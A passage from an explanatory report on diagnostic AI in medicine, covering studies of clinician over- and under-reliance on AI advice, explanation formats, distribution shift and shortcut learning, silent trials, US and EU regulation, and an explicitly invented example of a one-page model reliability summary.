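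Citations can be persuasive in the same way. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered text-only multiple-choice questions. After answering each question, they read the answer and sources given by an AI system called CORA, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and then gave a final answer of their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

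| Situation | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a source seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. The experiment doesn't prove that the citations changed their minds, because a physician who already found CORA convincing may have judged its sources more generously. The researchers asked the physicians to judge the sources separately from the answer, but that may be difficult.

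### Boxes, example films and confidence scores

A randomised experiment in 2022 compared two other kinds of explanation. The participants were 220 American physicians, of whom 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Each assessed eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI tool, which was correct for six X-rays and wrong for two. One group saw a box around the abnormal area, while the other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease beside the patient's own.

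| Advice | Physicians' accuracy with boxes | Physicians' accuracy with example films |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Boxes helped physicians more than example films when the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the difference was small and could easily be due to chance. Physicians also agreed with the tool more quickly when it displayed boxes, whether its advice was right or wrong. The researchers interpret this as physicians trusting the tool without checking it. Every physician received advice and an explanation, so the experiment doesn't show how either group would have done with a diagnosis but no explanation, or without AI.

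One of the eight films showed fluid in the lungs, a possible diagnosis for the 79-year-old. When the tool correctly identified the fluid, 149 of 159 physicians (94%) gave the right diagnosis, but only 10 of 54 (19%) did when it suggested pneumonia. The physicians had opened the film before the advice appeared. Some would have misread it without the advice, but that alone can't explain a gap of 75 percentage points.

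Anchoring may explain part of this. People tend to start from the first plausible answer they receive and adjust it too little. A doctor who sees "pneumonia" on the screen may look for signs that fit it and stop searching when she finds one. Experience does not reliably prevent such errors. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues at University Hospital Cologne found in 2023 that automation bias can impair radiologists of all experience levels when they read mammograms, according to Health Imaging.

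In the 2022 experiment, the tool also displayed a confidence score, chosen at random from 65% to 94%. When the advice was correct, physicians who were not radiologists did better with boxes than with example films only if the score was high. Radiologists did better with boxes only if the score was low. The researchers drew tighter boxes for higher scores, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the score from that of the box. The score had no clear effect on how sure the physicians were of their own diagnoses.

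The scores were random, so they contained no information about whether the advice was correct, and the experiment can't show whether a well-calibrated score would help. Few experiments have tested this on clinicians, and trials that give clinicians a prediction set with a known coverage rate are even harder to find. Most of the evidence for either display still comes from measurements of the software.

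### Reasoning and lists from a vision-language model

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of giving clinicians a list of diagnoses. The researchers asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short clinical description and at least one CT or MRI image. GPT-4 had received the same text and images. The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

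The last two columns give ranges because the results depended on whether the explanation was also correct. For the list, "followed" means the radiologist chose its first diagnosis.

| GPT-4's output | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% for the first diagnosis, 80% for the whole list | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
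| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps radiologists recognise when the model is wrong. Their results support this when reasoning is compared with the list, but not when it is compared with a diagnosis alone. Radiologists followed wrong answers about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, and no more often with a diagnosis alone.

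Part of the gain came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for this difference statistically. But when they excluded cases where the format changed whether GPT-4 was right, accuracy was 77.6% without AI, 89.6% with the diagnosis, 95.8% with the list and 94.0% with the reasoning, and the reasoning had no significant advantage. The explanation may therefore have helped less than the accuracy GPT-4 gained by reasoning.

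The result for the list suggests a risk for prediction sets too. In seven cases, the first diagnosis on GPT-4's list was wrong, and in three of those the right one appeared further down. Radiologists still tended to choose the first. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses can seem complete, which discourages doctors from considering others. Unlike this list, which always had five entries, a prediction set gets longer when the model is less certain. A trial would need to test whether clinicians understand and use that signal.

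GPT-4 is an old model, and current models make fewer mistakes on cases like these. The way radiologists respond to a wrong answer is less likely to have changed. Rarer mistakes may even be harder to catch, because a doctor who has seen a model give 50 right answers has less reason to check the next one.

Recent trials with written cases also suggest that clinicians using an AI system often diagnose no more accurately than the system does alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians used AI for either a first or a second opinion. Both methods improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but neither was clearly better than the AI alone. In Spitzer's experiment, GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists. Eye doctors did much better with the model in the randomised trial of EyeFM, but the trial did not test different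 explanations.

### Ignoring good advice and counting evidence twice

Clinicians can also rely on a model too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked radiologists to estimate the probability of abnormalities on chest X-rays. The data cover 227 radiologists and 324 patients (*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, 2026). In one version, 159 radiologists each read 60 X-rays, 15 in each of four conditions: the X-ray alone, with AI predictions, with the patient's history, and with both. The history included the reason for the scan, vital signs and laboratory results (*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*).

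On average, the radiologists performed better when they had the patient's history, but not when they had the AI's predictions. Agarwal and colleagues kept this conclusion in their August 2026 revision. The average combines films the AI got right with films it got wrong, so it could include both large gains and large losses. The AI's predictions were probabilities, so the experiment also suggests that showing radiologists a number is not enough to make them use it well.

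Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and wrongly treated it as independent of their own reading, although both were based on the same image.

The cost of giving a model too little weight is easy to calculate. Suppose that a model is right about 90% of films and a radiologist about 75%, that their mistakes are unrelated, and that the question has only two answers. When they disagree, the model is right 75% of the time:

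(0.90 × 0.25) ÷ (0.90 × 0.25 + 0.10 × 0.75) = 0.75

A radiologist who always kept her own answer would be wrong in three disagreements out of four.

A radiologist who treats the two readings as independent makes a different error, trusting them too much when they agree. Suppose the model and the radiologist are each right 75% of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right for 56.25% of films and both wrong for 6.25%, so a shared answer would be correct 90% of the time. But a faint or ambiguous film can mislead both. If they are both wrong for 15% of films, they are both right for 65%, and a shared answer is correct only 81% of the time (65 ÷ 80).

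The same can happen with the patient's history, for example if the model and the doctor have both read the 79-year-old's old report. An explanation could help by listing the evidence the model received, but it would make the problem worse if it persuasively described evidence the doctor had already considered.

Under-reliance and over-reliance can occur in the same group of clinicians. In Chanda's experiment, physicians rejected correct advice that would have fixed their mistake in 61 of 171 cases (about 36%), and gave up a correct answer for CORA's wrong one in 17 of 48 (about 35%). Although the rates were similar, rejecting correct advice led to more wrong answers because CORA was right much more often than it was wrong. Making these physicians more sceptical of all CORA's answers could easily have lowered their overall accuracy.

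*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which studies how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, also found that participants relied too much on their own first assessments. Its re-analysis of Agarwal's data gave suggestive evidence of similar behaviour among the radiologists. These results are compatible with the experiments in which wrong advice did great damage, because people can adjust too little to a model's advice on average and still be misled when that advice is wrong.

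### Time pressure and habit

Checking an explanation takes time. In Kayser's experiment, text and a map together added 7.1 seconds per film, or about 12 minutes over 100 films. A doctor in a hurry may read the conclusion without comparing it with the film, and so miss an error. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) cites an experiment in which time pressure made people rely more on automation when matching faces. Reading scans is a different task, but the effect probably carries over. Spitzer's radiologists had no time limit, so over-reliance might be worse on a busy shift.

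Clinicians' habits also change over months of use. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examined how radiologists in ordinary practice used software that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Their disagreement with the software fell sharply and then levelled off. According to the study, this pattern could mean either that the radiologists learned when the software was right or that they stopped checking.

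The radiologists accepted the AI's negative results more readily than its positive ones. Yet follow-up scans supported their decision more often when they overruled a negative result and diagnosed a clot than when they overruled a positive one. This suggests they could have questioned more of the negative results. Catching a missed clot takes more work than dismissing a false alarm, because the radiologist has to search the whole scan again instead of checking a specific finding.

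### Countermeasures and their costs

Any method that makes clinicians more critical of AI will also lead them to reject some correct advice. Suppose a model is right for 900 of 1,000 patients, and a warning raises the share of wrong answers that clinicians reject from 30% to 50%, which is 20 more patients. The warning also raises the share of right answers they reject from 5% to 8%, which is 27 more patients. Even if clinicians correctly diagnose every patient whose wrong answer they reject, the warning leaves seven more patients with a wrong diagnosis. It could still be worthwhile if the errors it prevents are more dangerous than those it causes.

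A doctor who writes down "probably heart failure" before seeing the model's answer can't later mistake the model's idea for her own. The record also lets a hospital count how often the model's advice corrects a wrong diagnosis or leads a doctor to abandon a correct one. But recording a diagnosis first is not strong protection against wrong advice by itself. The physicians in Chanda's study did this and still abandoned 15 of 23 correct answers when a source seemed to support CORA's mistake. Because they all recorded their answers first, the study can't show whether they would have done worse otherwise.

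Doctors who record their own reading before seeing the AI's may anchor on it. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic software's suggestions improved accuracy if they came before physicians had formed a hypothesis, but helped very little afterwards. Both orders were beneficial in Everett's trial. Recording a reading first also takes time, so a hospital might reserve it for cases where a wrong answer would do the most harm.

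**Showing evidence against the diagnosis.** Software that suggests heart failure for the 79-year-old could also display her fever and cough as evidence for pneumonia. This should counter anchoring by giving the doctor a reason to consider other diagnoses. Support for this is mostly indirect. In two studies covered by the 2026 review, explanations of wrong advice reduced clinicians' trust in or understanding of the AI, which may have made them less likely to accept the advice.

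However, a language model can write objections to any diagnosis, even a correct one. If it always lists two objections, doctors may ignore them or reject too many correct diagnoses. The objections would be more useful if they appeared only when a test had found a real conflict, such as when the model gives one diagnosis from the film and another from the text. Spitzer's results also suggest that just naming alternatives below the model's first choice is not enough.

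**Training on known failures.** Clinicians could have guarded against the bias in Jabbour's model if they had known that it overestimated the likelihood of pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Such a specific warning gives them a reason to distrust only some of a model's answers. In Google's study of prostate cancer grading, pathologists who remembered one such warning did better with the model, although the warning may not have been the reason.

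Clinician training can cover only known failures, and it goes out of date when the developer updates the model. It can also make doctors distrust the model too much. Pneumonia is common in very old patients, so a doctor who dismisses every pneumonia diagnosis the model makes in this group will miss real cases. The warning should therefore state how often the model is wrong in the group, and practice cases should include some where it is right.

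A hospital could leave out explanations that add little, or show them only when a clinician asks. The neurosurgeons' gain of 0.8 points from a saliency map was not significant, and Kayser's participants took longer to read films with explanations but were no more accurate overall. Hiding such explanations saves time and removes details that might make a wrong answer more convincing.

Some clinicians will object to hiding explanations, since many say they want them. Nearly half of Kayser's participants ranked the version without an explanation last. Hiding an explanation may also remove a useful warning, because a map that highlights an obviously wrong area can reveal a mistake. Software can't easily hide only the misleading explanations, since radiologists had to identify them in the experiment. The practical choice is therefore whether to show a whole category of explanation, and a hospital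 should base it on a trial that includes wrong AI answers and clinicians like its own.

Agarwal and colleagues go further, arguing that unless radiologists can learn to combine the evidence correctly, a hospital should usually give each case either to the AI or to a radiologist, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, and the physician Eric Topol also argue for separate roles, according to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025). Separating the roles prevents a model's explanation from misleading the radiologist, but it also removes the radiologist's chance to correct the model. That would be a serious loss for a patient like the 79-year-old if the model read only the film, because the radiologists in Agarwal's experiment did better when they had the patient's history.

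## Will the model work for this patient and this hospital, and who must show it?

A published accuracy figure measures how well a model performed on the patients, scanners and records in one study. The same model may do better or worse at a hospital where any of these differ. Researchers call such a difference in the data a distribution shift.

### Why accuracy falls at another hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained an image-only network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health. Its AUROC was 0.931 on new X-rays from those two institutions but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University.

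A network could identify which of the two institutions a film came from more than 99.9% of the time, perhaps helped by details such as the metal markers that label left and right. About 34% of Mount Sinai's films showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH's. A program that ranked every Mount Sinai film as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH film would therefore have had an AUROC of 0.861. The network's high score in the first test may partly reflect its ability to recognise the hospital, which did not help it in Indiana.

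Scanners differ in contrast and sharpness, and patients differ in age, build and other illnesses. Disease rates also vary, so a hospital may need to recalibrate a model's scores.

Models that read text can also make errors at a new hospital because doctors there write differently. Suppose that at one hospital, doctors write "pneumonia?" on the scan request only when they strongly suspect it. The word appears for 60% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 6. At a second hospital, the request form requires a suspected diagnosis, so doctors write "pneumonia?" for most people with a cough. The word appears for 90% of patients with pneumonia and 60% of the others, a ratio of 1.5. If 10% of patients at both hospitals have pneumonia, the word raises the chance to 40% at the first but only 14% at the second. A model trained at the first hospital would overestimate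 the risk at the second, even if the scanners and patients were identical.

A large test within one health system can't reveal this problem. Prima, a vision-language model from the University of Michigan, reads brain MRIs together with the patient's history and the doctor's reason for ordering the scan. Its developers trained it on more than 200,000 of the university's MRI studies and tested it on more than 30,000 over a year, according to Technology Networks' *This AI Model Can Diagnose a Brain MRI in Seconds*. Prima detected neurological conditions with up to 97.5% accuracy. The test also took place at Michigan, so it is good evidence about future patients there but weak evidence about a hospital whose doctors write scan requests differently.

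### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

A shortcut is a clue that appears alongside a disease in the training data but isn't a sign of the disease itself. One of the best-documented examples involves pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air leaking into the space around it. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain, which shows up clearly on an X-ray.

*Hidden stratification causes clinically meaningful failures in machine learning for medical imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) examined a classifier trained on a large public collection of chest X-rays. The classifier's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 when the patients with pneumothorax had a chest drain and 0.77 when they didn't. Most of the pneumothorax films in the test showed a drain, so the overall figure mainly reflects performance on patients whom doctors had already diagnosed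 and treated. The classifier did worse on patients without a drain, who are the ones who need a diagnosis.

Testing at a second hospital might not have exposed this shortcut, because hospitals everywhere use chest drains. The researchers found it by looking at the films and splitting the results by whether a drain was present. A multimodal model could learn the same shortcut from the words "chest drain in place" in the record, so testers would also need to split the results by whether the text mentions a drain.

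### Differences between groups of patients

Overall accuracy can also hide poor results for particular groups of people. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested CheXzero, a model trained on chest X-rays paired with reports, on five collections of X-rays from several countries. It labelled sick patients as healthy more often if they belonged to marginalised groups, and more often still if they belonged to some combinations of these groups, such as Black female patients. Radiologists showed smaller gaps between groups.

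CheXzero compares a film with short written descriptions of diseases and doesn't receive the patient's history. So the study shows that training on images and reports can produce such gaps, but not whether adding a history widens or narrows them. A history could narrow a gap by supplying a fact that the film doesn't show. It could also widen one, because people who see doctors less often have shorter records, and because a model can base its answer on how the patient is described. In the tests with missing images described earlier, models named different diseases for patients of different age, sex and race when there was no scan.

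Evidence on models that read both a scan and a patient's history is limited because most studies of them omit basic facts about their patients. A hospital can partly test how a model handles different patients by keeping the scan and symptoms the same and changing only the patient's sex or race in the text. Some changes in the model's answer are medically justified, since disease rates differ between groups, but the model should still report any finding that is plainly visible on the scan.

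### A silent trial

Before doctors see a model's answers, a hospital can run the model in the background during ordinary work and compare its answers with the doctors' reports. This is called a silent trial, or shadow mode. Northwell Health tested Aidoc's aneurysm detector this way on 3,856 brain scans, as described earlier.

The table shows the results after specialists reviewed the disagreements. The numbers marked "about" follow from the published percentages, assuming at most one finding per scan.

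| | Radiologist reported an aneurysm | Radiologist reported none |
|---|---|---|
| **Detector raised an alert** | About 110 agreed aneurysms | 55 real aneurysms, 46 false alarms |
| **Detector raised no alert** | 30 real aneurysms, about 11 false findings | About 3,600 scans |

Only about 142 scans, fewer than one in 25, needed a specialist's review, which makes this kind of trial affordable. But specialists did not check the 3,600 scans that both the detector and the radiologists had passed as clear. If specialists had reviewed a random 300 of these and found no aneurysms, up to about 1% of the 3,600, or 36 scans, could still have contained one. With 36 more aneurysms, the detector's sensitivity would be 71% instead of 85%, and the radiologists' would be 61% instead of 72%. Reviewing a sample would still be useful, because finding several missed aneurysms would be an important warning that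 the reported sensitivities were too high.

The results also differed between inpatients and outpatients. Russo reports that among inpatients, the detector found 18 additional aneurysms and raised seven false alarms, so 72% of its extra alerts were correct. Among outpatients, it found four additional aneurysms and raised more than four false alarms. Matthew Barish, a medical information officer at Northwell, suggested that scans from wards and emergency departments may be more complex, giving the software more chances to help. Four aneurysms are too few to measure the benefit for outpatients precisely, but a hospital with these results could reasonably switch the detector on for inpatients and emergency patients first.

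A hospital that wants to run its own silent trial could take these steps:

1. Write down the intended use, the groups to examine separately and the results that would justify going live. Staff who choose the standard after seeing the results can nearly always find one that the model meets.
2. Run the model on every eligible scan for long enough to include many patients with the disease. With 100 such patients, a sensitivity of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way.
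3. Have specialists review the disagreements, and a random sample of the agreements, without knowing which answer came from the model.
4. Compare the results by age, sex, ethnicity, scanner, department and type of finding.
5. Let a small group of clinicians use the model, and measure whether their own diagnoses improve.

The hospital also has to decide beforehand what to do when the model finds something a doctor missed. If reviewers wait until the end of a trial to look at these cases, a patient may go months without follow-up. A weekly review would avoid most of that delay without showing the alerts to the radiologists who read the scans.

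### What a multimodal model needs in addition

Aidoc's detector reads only images, so Northwell didn't have to test how it used a patient's history. For a model that reads both images and history, the hospital should save the exact text the model receives and when it receives it. Otherwise the text may include information added after the scan. If the hospital runs the model an hour late, the record may already contain the radiologist's report, and the model can copy the diagnosis from it.

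This risk is greatest in tests on past patients, whose records now include their final diagnoses. The study by Mosaic Clinical Technologies described earlier was one such test. These tests are faster than silent trials and can cover rare diseases, but the testers have to remove everything that doctors wrote after each scan. A hospital should also look at each condition separately, because in Mosaic's study the gain in detection ranged from 5.2% to 109.6% across 35 conditions on CT.

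The three-run check described earlier also helps here, with the results totalled across all patients. If the text alone does nearly as well as the scan and text together, the hospital may be paying for a model that mostly repeats what its doctors have written. If an image-only detector does as well as the combined model, it would be cheaper, and errors in the record would not affect it.

Serious errors in patient records are too rare in routine work to test for text dominance, where the model relies on the text over the scan. Staff can create such errors in a separate copy of the system by attaching another patient's old report, deleting the imaging request or reversing its wording. They should also compare the model's results across departments, because emergency doctors may write only a few words while a ward team pastes in several pages.

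### After launch and after updates

A silent trial becomes less informative as scanners, staff and patients change. The easiest thing to monitor is how often the model reports each disease. If it normally flags 20% of 700 films a week, staff should expect about 140 flags, and chance alone will almost always produce between about 108 and 172. A week with 190 flags means something has changed. The cause could be a flu outbreak, a new X-ray machine or a new request form, so staff have to look at the films to find out.

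Once doctors can see the model's answers, how often they disagree with it is a poor measure of its accuracy, since disagreement may fall only because they have stopped checking. Hospitals can avoid this problem by continuing the silent trial on a small random share of cases, hiding the model's answer until the doctor has finished the report. They also need to follow some patients to a final diagnosis, especially those the model cleared.

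The model needs a new test after each update, even if the developer reports that accuracy has improved. Suppose a hospital keeps 1,000 past cases with confirmed diagnoses. The old version is right on 880 and the new one on 890. The new version may have corrected 60 of the old one's mistakes and made 50 new ones. If most of the new mistakes are missed cancers, the update has made the model worse for that hospital. The developer shouldn't have access to these cases, since training on them would make the test meaningless.

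Updates can also come from a company the hospital has no contract with. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* points out that many generative products rely on another company's model, which may change after the product's release. A hospital should therefore ask its supplier for notice of changes to the underlying model and the hidden instructions, and for the right to keep the old version until it has tested the new one.

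### What US regulators require

US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains the four conditions for this exemption:

1. The software does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test or a pattern such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
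3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing the professional's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, instead of relying mainly on the software.

Software that analyses the 79-year-old's film fails the first condition, so it is a medical device even if it also uses her history, and no matter how well it explains its answer. The FDA gives the example of software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a proposed summary with a diagnosis. The agency doesn't intend to enforce device requirements for this software if it meets the other conditions, but it does intend to enforce them if the software also analyses the image.

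A program that suggested diagnoses from only her symptoms, vital signs and blood tests could qualify for the exemption. However, the FDA says software for urgent decisions does not meet the fourth condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. It also notes that automation bias increases in urgent situations. Even a text-only program might therefore be a regulated device if it were meant to guide her emergency treatment.

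For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends a plain-language description of the intended patients, the required inputs, the general method, the development data and the results of validation studies. The software should also point out missing, corrupted or unexpected data for the individual patient. These recommendations are not binding and apply to software that seeks the exemption. A company can describe its method and data without showing what determined a particular answer, so the 79-year-old's doctor could not learn from this information whether a model relied on her film or her old report.

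Generative AI devices may eventually have their own rules. In a discussion paper published in August 2026, which creates no duties for companies, the FDA proposes to assess these devices partly as hospitals assess doctors, with tests of competence followed by evidence from clinical conditions. That evidence could range from past patient data to silent trials and randomised studies, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that monitoring after launch may have to cover both the product and the general model it is built on.

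### US disclosure rules are shrinking

A different federal office, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies electronic health record systems. Its earlier rule, HTI-1, required certified systems to support 31 items of information about each predictive tool supplied by the system's developer, according to ONC's *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024). These included the tool's output, its intended use, uses outside its scope and descriptions of its training and test data. Users had to be able to open a plain-language version of this information from within the system, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). These requirements did not cover a radiology model that a hospital bought separately from another company.

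A new ONC rule, HTI-5, published on 28 October 2026, removes these requirements effective 28 December. It also ends the requirement for developers to manage the risks of their predictive tools, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026). ONC made the change partly because developers said most clinical users did not engage with the information. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the requirements.

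Low use is a better reason to redesign the information than to stop collecting it. A hospital's purchasing committee may need the details of the training data once, even if no doctor ever reads them. Clinicians in the interviews described earlier asked for much of the same information before adopting a model.

*ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (Legal 500, 2026) advises hospitals to review their agreements, because many of the capabilities that certification used to guarantee will now depend on contracts and market expectations. Hospitals can still demand these capabilities in their contracts, but a large hospital group has more power to negotiate than a small rural hospital, which may also have fewer staff to run its own tests of the model.

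### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent assessment under EU device law. Most diagnostic software falls into this category. Article 13 requires developers to supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and input data, and how to interpret its output. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe the system's performance for particular groups of people.

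Article 14 requires the system's design to let the people overseeing it understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires hospitals to assign this oversight to trained and competent staff, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. They must also ensure that any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative. For a multimodal model, that could include the request forms and old reports the hospital feeds into it.

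These duties won't apply to diagnostic devices until 2 August 2028, because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists separately, such as triaging emergency patients. The European Commission also proposed in December 2025 to move medical devices to a part of the Act where most of the high-risk duties would not apply directly. EU device law already requires clinical evidence before sale and surveillance afterwards.

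Article 13 requires enough transparency for users to interpret an output and use it appropriately. It doesn't prescribe a heatmap, written reasoning or any other explanation of each diagnosis. That flexibility is useful because such explanations can easily mislead, but it leaves developers and regulators to decide what counts as enough transparency.

### A one-page reliability summary

Hospitals could give clinicians the most useful results of these checks on a single page. Google's Model Cards describe a model's training data, intended uses and performance in one or two pages, but not how clinicians should apply it. Model Facts is adapted from the boxes that explain a drug's benefits and risks to patients, and also covers when not to use the model. The clinicians and AI experts Mingels interviewed wanted to combine the strengths of such formats, with a short summary first, optional detail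 underneath and access from the software they already use. They found a section on the balance of patient groups important but too technical, and suggested a table or graph instead.

FUTURE-AI, an international consensus guideline for medical AI, is broader and has six principles: fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. Kladny and colleagues note that it includes calibrated uncertainty under traceability. A clinician's page based on these principles would include results by patient group, results from the local hospital, a record of the model's version and inputs, and a check of the confidence scores.

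The example below is invented, including the product, the hospital and every number. It describes a model that flags pneumonia using the chest X-ray, the imaging request and earlier reports.

| Item | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Use it for | A second opinion on possible pneumonia in adults in the emergency department |
| Do not use it for | Children, pregnant patients, or ruling out pneumonia in a patient who is very ill |
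| What it reads | Today's film, the request and the last two chest X-ray reports. It does not read earlier films or blood tests. |
| Where we tested it | Silent trial here on 4,000 patients, 600 of whom had pneumonia. Two radiologists decided the diagnosis, using CT where available. |
| How many cases it finds | 510 of 600 (85%). It misses about one in seven. |
| When it flags pneumonia | Right for 510 of 850 patients (60%) |
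| Where it does worse | Patients over 75 with known heart failure: right for 80 of 170 flags (47%; likely range 40% to 55%) |
| Its confidence score | Too high. Of 300 flags marked 90% or above, 210 were right (70%). |
| If an old report is wrong | Attaching another patient's report changed 44 of 200 correct answers (22%). Check the name and date. |
| If the request is blank | It found pneumonia in 84 of 120 test cases (70%). |
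| What it has already counted | Fever, cough and any diagnosis in the request. Do not add them to its score again. |
| Version | 3.2, tested in May 2026. This page expires when the developer updates the model. |
| Problems | Report wrong or strange answers to the imaging safety team. |

The overall figure would mislead the 79-year-old's doctor. If the model flagged pneumonia on her film, the chance that it was right would be 60% based on that figure, but the better estimate is 47% because she is over 75 and her record mentions heart failure. A confidence score of 90% would not justify much more certainty, because the hospital has not checked the scores separately for patients like her.
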